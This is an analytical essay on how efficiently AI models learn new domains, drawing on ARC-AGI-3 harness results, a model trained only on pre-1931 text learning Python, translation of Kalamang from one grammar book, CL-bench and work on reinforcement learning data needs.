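OpenAI then changed two settings to keep the model's reasoning from one action to the next and to summarise old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model's parameters were the same, so about two thirds of the higher score depended on its access to earlier reasoning and messages.

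A system that learns in context keeps a rule it has worked out only if the context contains a record of it, so a low score can mean that the model learned the rule and then lost it.

The foundation's current Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

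The Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the Adapter had no reasoning to retain, and the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

### Whether the Adapter is fair

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation and on a proprietary harness that rivals can't use. Unequal access is a good reason not to rank companies by their Adapter scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that Astra learned the games, because the foundation describes only memory features in the Adapter and nothing about how to play.

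A harness that contains such help can be very misleading. When the foundation and Duke University tested Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness, it scored 97.1% on a game they knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

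Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the more striking claim that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's general-purpose agent software. That would mean Opus 5, which has an official score of 30%, needed only better supporting software. But the company is advertising its own product and doesn't state which set of games it used, so the claim is weak evidence until someone reproduces the result on games the company hasn't seen.

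Results from the contest for open systems suggest that good support doesn't have to be elaborate. Tufa Labs won an interim prize with Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model that wrote code to help it play. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made the results worse. Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%.

### Evidence that the models learn during play

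With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

Astra's notes show some of this happening. It invented a compact notation for each game, recording how long each mechanism was, which control changed it and what order to use them in. In another setup, where it could also write and run code, it began tu93 with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added rules for fighting the guards, followed by a model of the moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. A system that had memorised the solution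 wouldn't need to build up its understanding in stages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, who says the model is a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. He is right by the test's measure. Astra needed very little in-domain data, and the 55 games in the semi-private set weren't publicly available.

However, the 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted. Those figures mostly reflect the price of computing and people's time, but they confirm that a model can make up for scarce experience by using more computation.

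The foundation also stresses that the games have fixed goals and, like the Atari games, deterministic rules. Because the rules are deterministic, one observation is enough to show what a key does in a given position. A manager who changes a price and sees sales rise has learned far less, because sales might have risen anyway.

### Evidence that the games were less unfamiliar

A faster learner and a better-prepared learner can both win in few actions, so the action count can't tell them apart.

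The foundation's own paper provides an argument for better preparation. It says that reasoning models work well in fields where pretraining has given them enough knowledge and they can get exact feedback on their answers. By contrast, it says human reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge. That seems overstated, given how badly people played Dubey's game once they couldn't use what they knew about objects.

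Tufa Labs attributes its gains to better base models and to a model that can handle images as well as text, not to anything it built for the games. Better general pretraining seems to have made these games easier, but it could have done so by improving either the model's knowledge or its ability to learn.

The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical test, they asked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

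This test is lenient. Suppose each game takes a 500-line program and the two programs share 400 lines. A combined program would have 600 lines, only 40% shorter than the two separate programs together, so the games count as distinct. When the separate programs are equally long, a pair of games fails only if one program of that length solves both. The test excludes near-copies but allows a lot of shared structure, so a model that has already learned to track objects, search mazes and avoid patrols may start a "new" game with much of what it needs.

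### Evidence of training on similar games

Developers may also have trained their models on games like these. The foundation published 25 of them along with the format, so a company could build many more in the same style. The foundation suspects developers of doing the same, deliberately or not, with the grid puzzles.

The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after the format became public. Annotators could have labelled good actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar games, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploring and discovering rules. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. ARC Prize attributes it to better logical reasoning, which describes how the model plays but not the training that produced it.

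The timing fits both targeted training and general progress. Opus 5 matched the previous top scores on both sets of grid puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved difficult mathematical problems before it could play the games. OpenAI's memory experiment shows that some of the low scores understated what models could already do.

The three explanations are also compatible. Like Baxter's learner, a model that has trained on many games of one kind can learn the next one in a few moves. Before a model could learn an unfamiliar profession this way, someone would have to build a large and varied collection of practice tasks, which is much harder than for games because no studio can write a profession's rules.

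### Games outside the benchmark

Testing models on new games that don't follow the ARC-AGI-3 format is one way to separate these explanations. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that this was a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that the improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than the twentyfold increase on ARC-AGI-3.

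The results on individual games in Ning's benchmark are more revealing than the total score. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised them rather than learned them by playing. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though his benchmark can't identify which data Anthropic used. This is the best evidence against reading the ARC-AGI-3 results purely as faster learning, but it comes from one small benchmark and predates Astra.

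Results from commercial games are more favourable. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read a guide to it. But it could have read a great deal about the original Slay the Spire, and a person who had played the original for years would also expect to do well on their first evening with the sequel.

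## A language model trained on pre-1931 text that is asked to write Python

When a current model does well in a supposedly new field, its training text may have contained something similar, and outsiders usually can't check. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text written before the field existed. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls these "vintage" language models.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest language model trained on pre-1931 text that they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They then showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. This is probably the closest thing yet to a clean test of how well a model can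 learn an unfamiliar field from a little data from that field.

They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each model took roughly $2\times10^{22}$ operations.

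### Learning from a few functions

The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and automated tests run the code to check it. *SWE-bench* (2023) notes that most problems of this kind need only a few lines of code.

The prompt also contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. These and the problem itself were the only in-domain data talkie had. It got no manual and no explanation of what a computer is, and its parameters did not change.

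Levine and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

A model that is right once in a thousand attempts therefore has almost a 10% chance of getting credit, and one that is right once in a hundred has a 63% chance. The model doesn't have to identify which of its answers is correct. This makes the measure very generous, but it is still useful because reinforcement learning can build on even a rare success.

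The researchers repeated the test with pairs of vintage and modern models of different sizes, trained with about $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations. The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts, although their scores rose slowly and steadily with more computation. The modern models also did poorly. The highest mark on the chart is 25%, so they seem to have solved at most about a quarter of the problems, even with 100 attempts.

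The modern models had domain-specific experience before the test because the web pages they were trained on included code, so the gap between the twins doesn't show which of them learns faster. The vintage score is more informative because it shows how far general training in English, arithmetic and science gets a model of this size when it sees its first few programs.

The only correct answers from vintage models were simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, and small changes to examples in the prompt. Levine and colleagues say the models' ability to write Python is still far from notable.

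### Turning a plus into a minus

Their most interesting success involves a cipher. The problem supplies a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asks for a function that decodes it. These are the important parts of the function in the prompt and of talkie's answer:

```
Encode:  chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
Decode:  chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
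```

Here `ord` turns a letter into its code number (97 for *a*), and `chr` turns a number back into a letter. `%` gives the remainder after a division, so letters shifted past *z* start again at *a*. To encode *x*, number 120, the program calculates 120 + 5 − 97 = 28. The remainder after dividing by 26 is 2, and adding 97 gives 99, the number for *c*.

Talkie copied the function and changed the first plus to a minus. Decoding *c* now gives 99 − 5 − 97 = −3. Python counts the remainder of −3 as 23, and 23 + 97 is 120, which is *x* again. (In the programming language C, the remainder would be −3, and the same change would fail for the letters *a* to *e*. Talkie had little chance of knowing which convention Python uses.)

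Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Blind luck is unlikely. The line of code has nearly 80 characters, and each could be replaced with over 90 others, so there are more than 7,000 possible single-character changes. A hundred random guesses would find the right one less than 2% of the time.

But a model that simply copied the function and flipped one of its three plus and minus signs at random would also be right a third of the time. Talkie needed to connect one pair of opposites, "encode" and "decode", with another, plus and minus. Both pairs were familiar in 1930, and ciphers of this type go back to Julius Caesar. This is transfer to a field that didn't exist when the training text was written, but a very small amount of it.

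### What could make the result look too bad

Talkie is weak even on subjects its training text covers. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports its scores on ARC, a test of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren that is unrelated to ARC-AGI. Talkie got 55.8% of the easy questions and 35.6% of the hard ones right. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 50.8% and 28.2%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4% and 51.6%.

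The model does poorly even on questions about its own era. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6% on knowledge questions, compared with 94.4% for Kimi K3, a large modern model. A model this limited would probably do badly at Python even if fast learning from a general background is possible.

Errors in the scanned text account for some of the weakness. The training text all began on paper, and older software for turning scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Their sample page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has carets and stray quotation marks in the middle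 of words. Such errors could be especially harmful for programming, where a single misplaced symbol can stop a program from running, though nobody has tested that.

HumanEval may also understate talkie's ability because its instructions are in the English of modern programmers, which is unfamiliar to talkie. Luo and colleagues revised a multiple-choice test about everyday situations by removing questions that needed modern knowledge and rewriting many of the rest in older prose. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's stayed at about 52%.

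However, basic numeracy doesn't seem to be the problem. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and arithmetic. It was further behind on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

The test was also harder than most people's first encounter with programming. Talkie's hundred attempts were independent, so it got no error messages and could not learn from failed programs. A beginner with a computer who left out a bracket would find out within seconds. She would probably also have a manual, whereas talkie had only a few functions in its prompt. Other researchers have put an entire grammar book in a prompt to teach a model a human language.

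### What could make it look too good

Some later text got past the filters. Levine and colleagues used a program that looks for short runs of words that don't belong to the period, but talkie can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure this leakage by asking talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930 and counting how often it supplied correct information that wasn't already in the question. The original model did so for 0.3% of the events and the conversational version for 0.9%, and neither gave both correct information and the right year for any of them. The figure for the original model may understate the leakage, because that model also had trouble recalling what it had read about earlier events. By the same standard, it supplied correct information about only 8.8% of the events before 1931,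 compared with 53.3% for the conversational version.

The researchers traced two leaks in their own model to an error in library records. Later volumes of a journal or series can be listed under the date of the first, so a filter with a 1913 cut-off lets in much later text. If talkie's training text has the same fault, it could include articles about computing from journals founded before 1931. That would make the cipher answer less impressive, but it wouldn't support the optimist's case, since talkie would have done badly despite some exposure to computing.

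The older text also contains ideas relevant to programming. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published step-by-step instructions for calculating a series of numbers on Charles Babbage's planned computing machine, and in 1854 George Boole published his algebra of logic. Python borrows English words such as "if", "for", "not" and "return", which keep some of their ordinary meaning. Programming is new to the model, but less strange than the platform game that Dubey and colleagues redrew to hide every familiar object.

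### After 100,000 practice sessions

A researcher who publishes as ricdomolm has released a version of talkie fine-tuned to repair software. It learned from 100,000 recorded sessions in which a program reads files, runs commands and edits code to fix a bug. The bugs came from SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 repair tasks based on 128 real software projects.

The final test used real bugs from SWE-bench. The model gets a bug report and a copy of the project, and has to produce a change that passes the project's tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes most tasks in the version used here as simple bug fixes. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 of 446 bugs in five runs, an average of 20, or 4.48%.

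This is much more impressive than adding two numbers. Ordinary modern models can also do very badly at it before such training. Dettmers (2026), an AI researcher, recalls that an open model with 8 billion parameters solved almost none of the SWE-bench tasks when he started working on them.

But talkie got an enormous amount of practice. The 400,000 sessions used in the same researcher's earlier project, *mini-coder* (2026), came to about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's sessions were of similar length, it trained on about 1.4 billion tokens, seven times as much language as Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. A larger modern model, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, produced the mini-coder sessions. If talkie's came from a similar source, it learned by copying an expert rather than by trial and error.

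The modern twin is the relevant comparison because it got the same training on the same kind of sessions. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that it solved 31, 23 and 23 bugs in three runs, an average of 25.7, or 5.75%. Two of those runs only equalled talkie's best result. With so few runs and this much variation, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

Knowledge of the modern world could still matter for learning to program, even though the two models' scores are close. Both models fail 19 times out of 20, so their scores can't differ by much. Practice could also have made up for the twin's head start. In the theory of sample bounds, a better prior reduces the number of examples needed by a certain amount, which might matter a lot after 250 sessions and hardly at all after 100,000.

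Models that began with more programming experience did far better.

| Model | Parameters | Text used in pretraining | Practice sessions | Bugs fixed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | Pre-1931 English | 100,000 | 4.48% |
| Modern twin | 13 billion | Web pages | 100,000 | 5.75% |
| mini-coder | 1.7 billion | Modern text and code | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM | 32 billion | Modern text and a lot of code | 5,016 | 40.2% |

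Featherless' *ricdomolm/mini-coder-1.7b* reports mini-coder's score, and *SWE-smith* (2025) reports SWE-agent-LM's. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and amount of pretraining, and the sets of bugs were not identical. Still, SWE-agent-LM had a twentieth as much practice as talkie and fixed nine times as large a share of the bugs. It scored about 7% before that practice, so it wasn't already an expert at these repairs. This supports the objector's view that a few examples help a lot mainly when the learner already knows the field or a closely related one.

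The fine-tuned model's context window, the most text it could take into account at once, was 32,768 tokens during the test, half the maximum length used in its training. Long repair sessions may not have fitted. But the twin had the same window, so the limit can't explain why their scores were so close.

Another version of talkie apparently learned from far less data. PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code*, an automatic summary of an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the model fixed a bug in xarray, a Python library, after fine-tuning on 250 samples. The summary suggests that reasoning ability may matter more than the volume of training data. One repaired bug is weak evidence for that unless we also know how many others the model tried to fix and how the modern twin would do after the same 250 samples.

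### Larger models and other cut-off dates

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026, which would have helped show whether the slow improvement on HumanEval continues. The model doesn't seem to have appeared on schedule. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

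The method has spread to other languages and dates. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) models trained on Polish from before 1918. *Wieszcz-XIX* also mentions ChronoGPT, a series with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its makers built the series so that a model used for forecasting couldn't have been trained on later text.

To study how background knowledge affects learning in people and machines, researchers could train a similar series of models on text up to 1930, 1960 and 1990, give each the same Python lessons, and measure how many fewer examples the later models need. This would measure how much knowledge of a neighbouring field helps, which researchers can't do with a single cut-off.

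Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model would get no lessons in the new theory. Leakage would also be a far bigger problem, because one misdated physics textbook could give away the answer.

The supply of old text limits all these experiments. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far fewer than the largest current models train on. To match those models, a model trained only on pre-1931 text would need a training method that lets it learn far more from each token.

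## A language learned from one grammar book

Talkie had only a few example functions to learn Python from. Current language models can read an entire textbook in the prompt, which is closer to how an adult studies a new subject. Since 2023, researchers have used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, to test how much a model can learn this way.

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang. It has almost no presence online and no close relative with many speakers, so a model has to learn the language almost entirely from the prompt. The linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of Kalamang in 2022. With the speakers' permission, she, Garrett Tanzer and their colleagues turned it into a test called *Machine Translation from One Book*.

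The test gives the model the grammar, a word list and translated sentences, then asks it to translate a new sentence. *Cartridges* (2025) reports 375 translated sentences. One example in the grammar begins *bal se sorat na*, "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish", *na* is "eat" and *se* is roughly "already". The ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten.

The score, called chrF, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. Someone who wrote *sor* instead of *sorat* would get partial credit. But a correct translation loses marks if it uses different words from the reference.

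Tanzer provided the human score himself. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then spent several weeks translating while consulting the sentence pairs and the internet.

### Reaching the human score

The first models couldn't fit all the material in their prompts. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the original scores for translating into Kalamang as 45.8 for the model and 57.0 for the human. In February 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens. With the whole book in its prompt, it scored 59.1.

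Later results are similar. Shaw and colleagues got a score of 56.6 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Meta's *Llama 4* page lists 54.0 for its Maverick model with half the book and 50.8 with all of it, so the second half didn't help. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Google claimed only that Gemini had learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same material. Even that claim was hard to check. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5 Pro Launch* quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. Gemini's two-point lead over Tanzer means little, since Shaw and colleagues found a standard deviation of about three points when they ran the test.

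Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, list other weaknesses. Each translation direction has only 50 test sentences, all short and easy. The human learner could have learned from the test sentences as he worked through them. To supplement the chrF scores, Google had him rate the quality of both the model's translations and his own, although he isn't fluent.

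### Examples and explanations

A grammar book contains both explanations, such as a paragraph on when to use *-at*, and examples, such as the sentence about the dog. Aycock and colleagues separated the two to find out which the model was learning from. They used the book's formatting to extract every translated sentence, phrase and word, and treated the rest as explanation. They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of 1.5 Pro. Their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they use chrF++, a version of the measure that also includes word order.

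| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Up to five examples for each word in the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book, and nearly as well into Kalamang. That gap shrank from 3.6 points to 0.7 when the researchers laid the examples out neatly, with a word-by-word translation under each.

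The explanations alone still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. But the explanations contain many Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict the score for each kind of prompt from the share of the test's vocabulary it contained. After controlling for this, they found no significant benefit from the explanations. They compared so few kinds of prompt that the analysis could have missed a small benefit.

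Vocabulary probably matters so much because it is arbitrary, whereas a model that has the right words can form a passable short sentence from what it has learned about languages in general.

Results from a small translation model support this explanation. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, which could already translate between 200 languages, on about 1,200 sentences from the book. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse when translating into English, scoring 28.6. NLLB needed few examples of Kalamang because it had already been trained on the same task in so many other languages, as Baxter's theorem would predict.

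The last row of the table suggests that the model also had trouble finding relevant material. It translated into Kalamang better with 800 words of relevant examples, picked out by an automatic search, than with a book more than 100 times as long.

### Whether models can learn from instruction

Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that people and language models learn differently, because people tend to learn problem-solving tasks better from worked examples with explanations, while the model did best with plain examples. However, Visser wrote her grammar to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it.

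Shaw and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar, carefully looking up each word and then the relevant rules. He scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's example sentences. So the linguist didn't get much more out of the grammar's explanations than the model did.

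These scores are far below those for Kalamang, probably in large part because the sentences were harder. One, for example, was about wearing gloves and safety glasses before using a long grass cutter. Native speakers also compared the translations blind with those of other native speakers. On a scale where 100% means the two are indistinguishable, the model's best result on these sentences was 15% for fluency and 29% for accuracy of meaning. The linguist got 12% and 27%, so neither had learned Kanuri to a standard its speakers would accept.

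Models can follow explicit rules without any examples, at least when there aren't too many rules. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages, so no model could have seen them before. The grammar for each pair was a list of exact rules. For English and Japanese, one such rule would be that the verb comes before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*. Other rules pair individual words.

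OpenAI's GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was very small and the sentences very short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached the several thousand rules needed for a human language. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the list, making up a word or leaving one untranslated. Every word was in the prompt, so these were largely failures to find the right entry.

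Petty and colleagues also found that an unfamiliar script seriously hindered GPT-5, but an unfamiliar word order did not. The model did just as well when the new language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of human languages. But it did worse when the same words were written in Cyrillic instead of Latin letters, worse again in Hebrew letters, and terribly in Hebrew with vowel marks.

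### Rules, procedures and findings that exist only in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test well beyond languages. Experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them, spending about 20 hours on each set. The material includes the legal system of a fictional country, the manual for an invented product, the syntax of a new programming language and records of experiments.

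To keep the necessary knowledge out of the models' training, the experts invented material, altered real material (by changing a historical event or a scientific definition, for example), or chose subjects so specialised or recent that training text would barely cover them. Altered material is especially demanding because the model has to ignore what it learned in training. To check that the tasks depended on the material, the researchers reran the test without it, and the model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

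With the material, the ten models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1%. These were leading models in late 2025, before the large improvements on ARC-AGI-3, so the scores may badly understate what current models can do. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) tested twelve methods of helping models on the same benchmark and found that they improved little on putting everything in the prompt.

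The scoring is also strict. Each task has about 17 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. If a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A low score therefore doesn't mean the model learned almost nothing.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into types, and many answers had more than one. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the material, 62% misapplied something in it, and 35% broke formatting instructions. About 1% were refusals, usually on the grounds that there was not enough information. Stronger models generally ignored less of the material but still often misapplied it.

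In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro consulted the manual and correctly refused to use the command. But the alternative it proposed left out the required request for airspace clearance, which the same manual described, and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

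Models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to discover a pattern in data or reason about a simulated environment. They did much better at applying written regulations, where GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In the Kalamang results, by contrast, examples were more useful than rules, probably because a translator can often reuse parts of an example without stating the rule behind it. Predicting the path of an electron from a table of measurements requires knowing the law that governs it.

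### Learning from the prompt and learning by fine-tuning

A model can be worse at using sentences it was fine-tuned on than the same sentences in its prompt. Suppose a developer trains a model on "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley". Training makes the model more likely to write "Presley" after "Lincoln is better at chess than", but it doesn't directly make the model more likely to write "Lincoln" after "Presley is worse at chess than". Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. If the sentence is in the prompt instead, the model processes it together with the question and can apply its general ability to reword and compare statements.

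In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland compared both methods with human learning. They invented rankings of chess ability for Einstein, Elvis Presley and three US presidents. Learners judged true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, with each pair of names always in the same order, and found out whether each answer was right. The researchers then tested them with the order of the names reversed and on people who weren't neighbours.

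With the original statements in the prompt, the three models, versions of Llama and DeepSeek with about 70 billion parameters, passed 90% on those statements after two repetitions. People took ten repetitions on average and fine-tuned models took 35. By the end, the fine-tuned models answered every original statement correctly, but they did no better than chance when the names were reversed. They scored 79% on the test overall, or 73% if the ranking put Presley above Einstein, compared with 90% and 86% for people. Models with the statements in the prompt did better than fine-tuned models but not as well as people.

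The human scores are somewhat inflated because they cover only the 54 of 72 participants who had learned the original statements well. But the difference on reversed statements is too large for this selection to explain, since the fine-tuned models did better on the originals than the people did.

Many of the participants had worked out the full ranking and kept it in mind without being told to. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the rest and answered faster. Llama didn't produce such a ranking on its own, even when told to reason before answering. When the researchers put the finished ranking in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly. Newer models that reason at length might well work out the ranking themselves, but that wouldn't improve what fine-tuning stores.

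### After the context ends

Even after translating Kalamang for hours with the grammar book, a model can barely translate it in a new session without the book. The developer can supply the book again, but the model must then reprocess all of it.

Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, tried to make such learning permanent with very little outside data. Their method uses the written material and three sample questions:

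1. A model splits the material into separate facts or rules.
2. It selects a few of them and writes a question to which they apply.
3. It answers the question with only the relevant facts or rules in the prompt.
4. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the same answer without them.

The researchers tested this on 30 invented shop discounts, such as 15% off books for teachers. After training on about 8,000 of its own questions, an 8-billion-parameter model calculated 36% of prices correctly without the rules in its prompt, more than it had with them. So fine-tuning can give a model knowledge it can apply, if the training includes practice in applying it.

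The method worked less well for Kalamang. The model scored 15.9 on chrF when translating into English without the book, and 24.5 after training on 16,000 questions. Cartridges, a method that stores the material in a compact memory outside the parameters, scored 19.1. Asawa and colleagues write in one place that their result matches having the book in the prompt, and in another that it falls short. The method also depends on what the model can already do. One version of Llama got under 5% of the shop prices right with the rules in its prompt, and training made it slightly worse.

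Like the programs that practise inside a world model, this approach replaces scarce data with a lot of computation. That helps the optimist's case, because a company can pay for the computation once and then copy the trained model. If a field fits in one book, the company may not need to train the model on it, since it can keep the book in the prompt. A profession is harder, because what someone learns in their fifth year builds on the previous four, and much of it was never in a book. The Kalamang models did about as well as a person who had studied part-time for a few weeks, which is impressive, but a few weeks of study isn't enough to master a language.

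## Professional skills taught to language models

During pretraining, a large language model reads more law, medicine and accounting than any professional could in a lifetime. If networks learned slowly only because they lacked prior knowledge, the model would then need just a few examples to learn each further skill, as an educated adult often does. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it needs far more. If he is right, this is the strongest evidence that prior knowledge does not explain the whole gap in sample efficiency between humans and networks.

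### Hundreds of experts for one skill

Patel's evidence comes from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit professionals to produce training material. They advertise for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who can write realistic securities filings, and consultants who can write market research. These experts write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up rubrics for scoring answers. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

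Models also practise on tasks that software can score, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to this practice. It adds that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

Patel says that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, support this. They trained a small model on 1,209 maths problems, and it did best after 1,560 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or about 1,300 attempts per problem. With 7,500 problems, it made about 270 attempts at each.

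The figures for experts and revenue are Patel's own claims. Even if they are accurate, they show how much data companies buy, which may be far more than a model needs to become competent. A company with millions of customers wants its model to handle every kind of securities filing reliably. Patel points out that it also spreads the cost of training over billions of sessions, so it can afford to be wasteful.

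The software-repair models give a better idea of how much practice is needed. The best of them, SWE-agent-LM, had about 5,000 practice sessions. That is much less than Patel's description suggests, but a programmer who fixed five bugs every working day would take four years to fix that many. A lack of background can't explain the difference, because the model had seen a lot of code in pretraining.

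Patel has a second argument, based on a report by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks rivals catch up quickly because data drives most of the progress, and they can collect data by querying a competitor's model. They can't copy its training techniques that way. The short gap is some evidence for his view, but researchers also publish papers and change jobs, so the techniques may spread almost as fast.

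### Why practice needs some early successes

Experts have to write examples partly because of how reinforcement learning works. A common method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares their scores. Suppose attempt $i$ gets a score $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight in training is then

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

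where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. A positive weight makes the model more likely to write something similar again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If one of eight attempts is right, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about which attempts to prefer.

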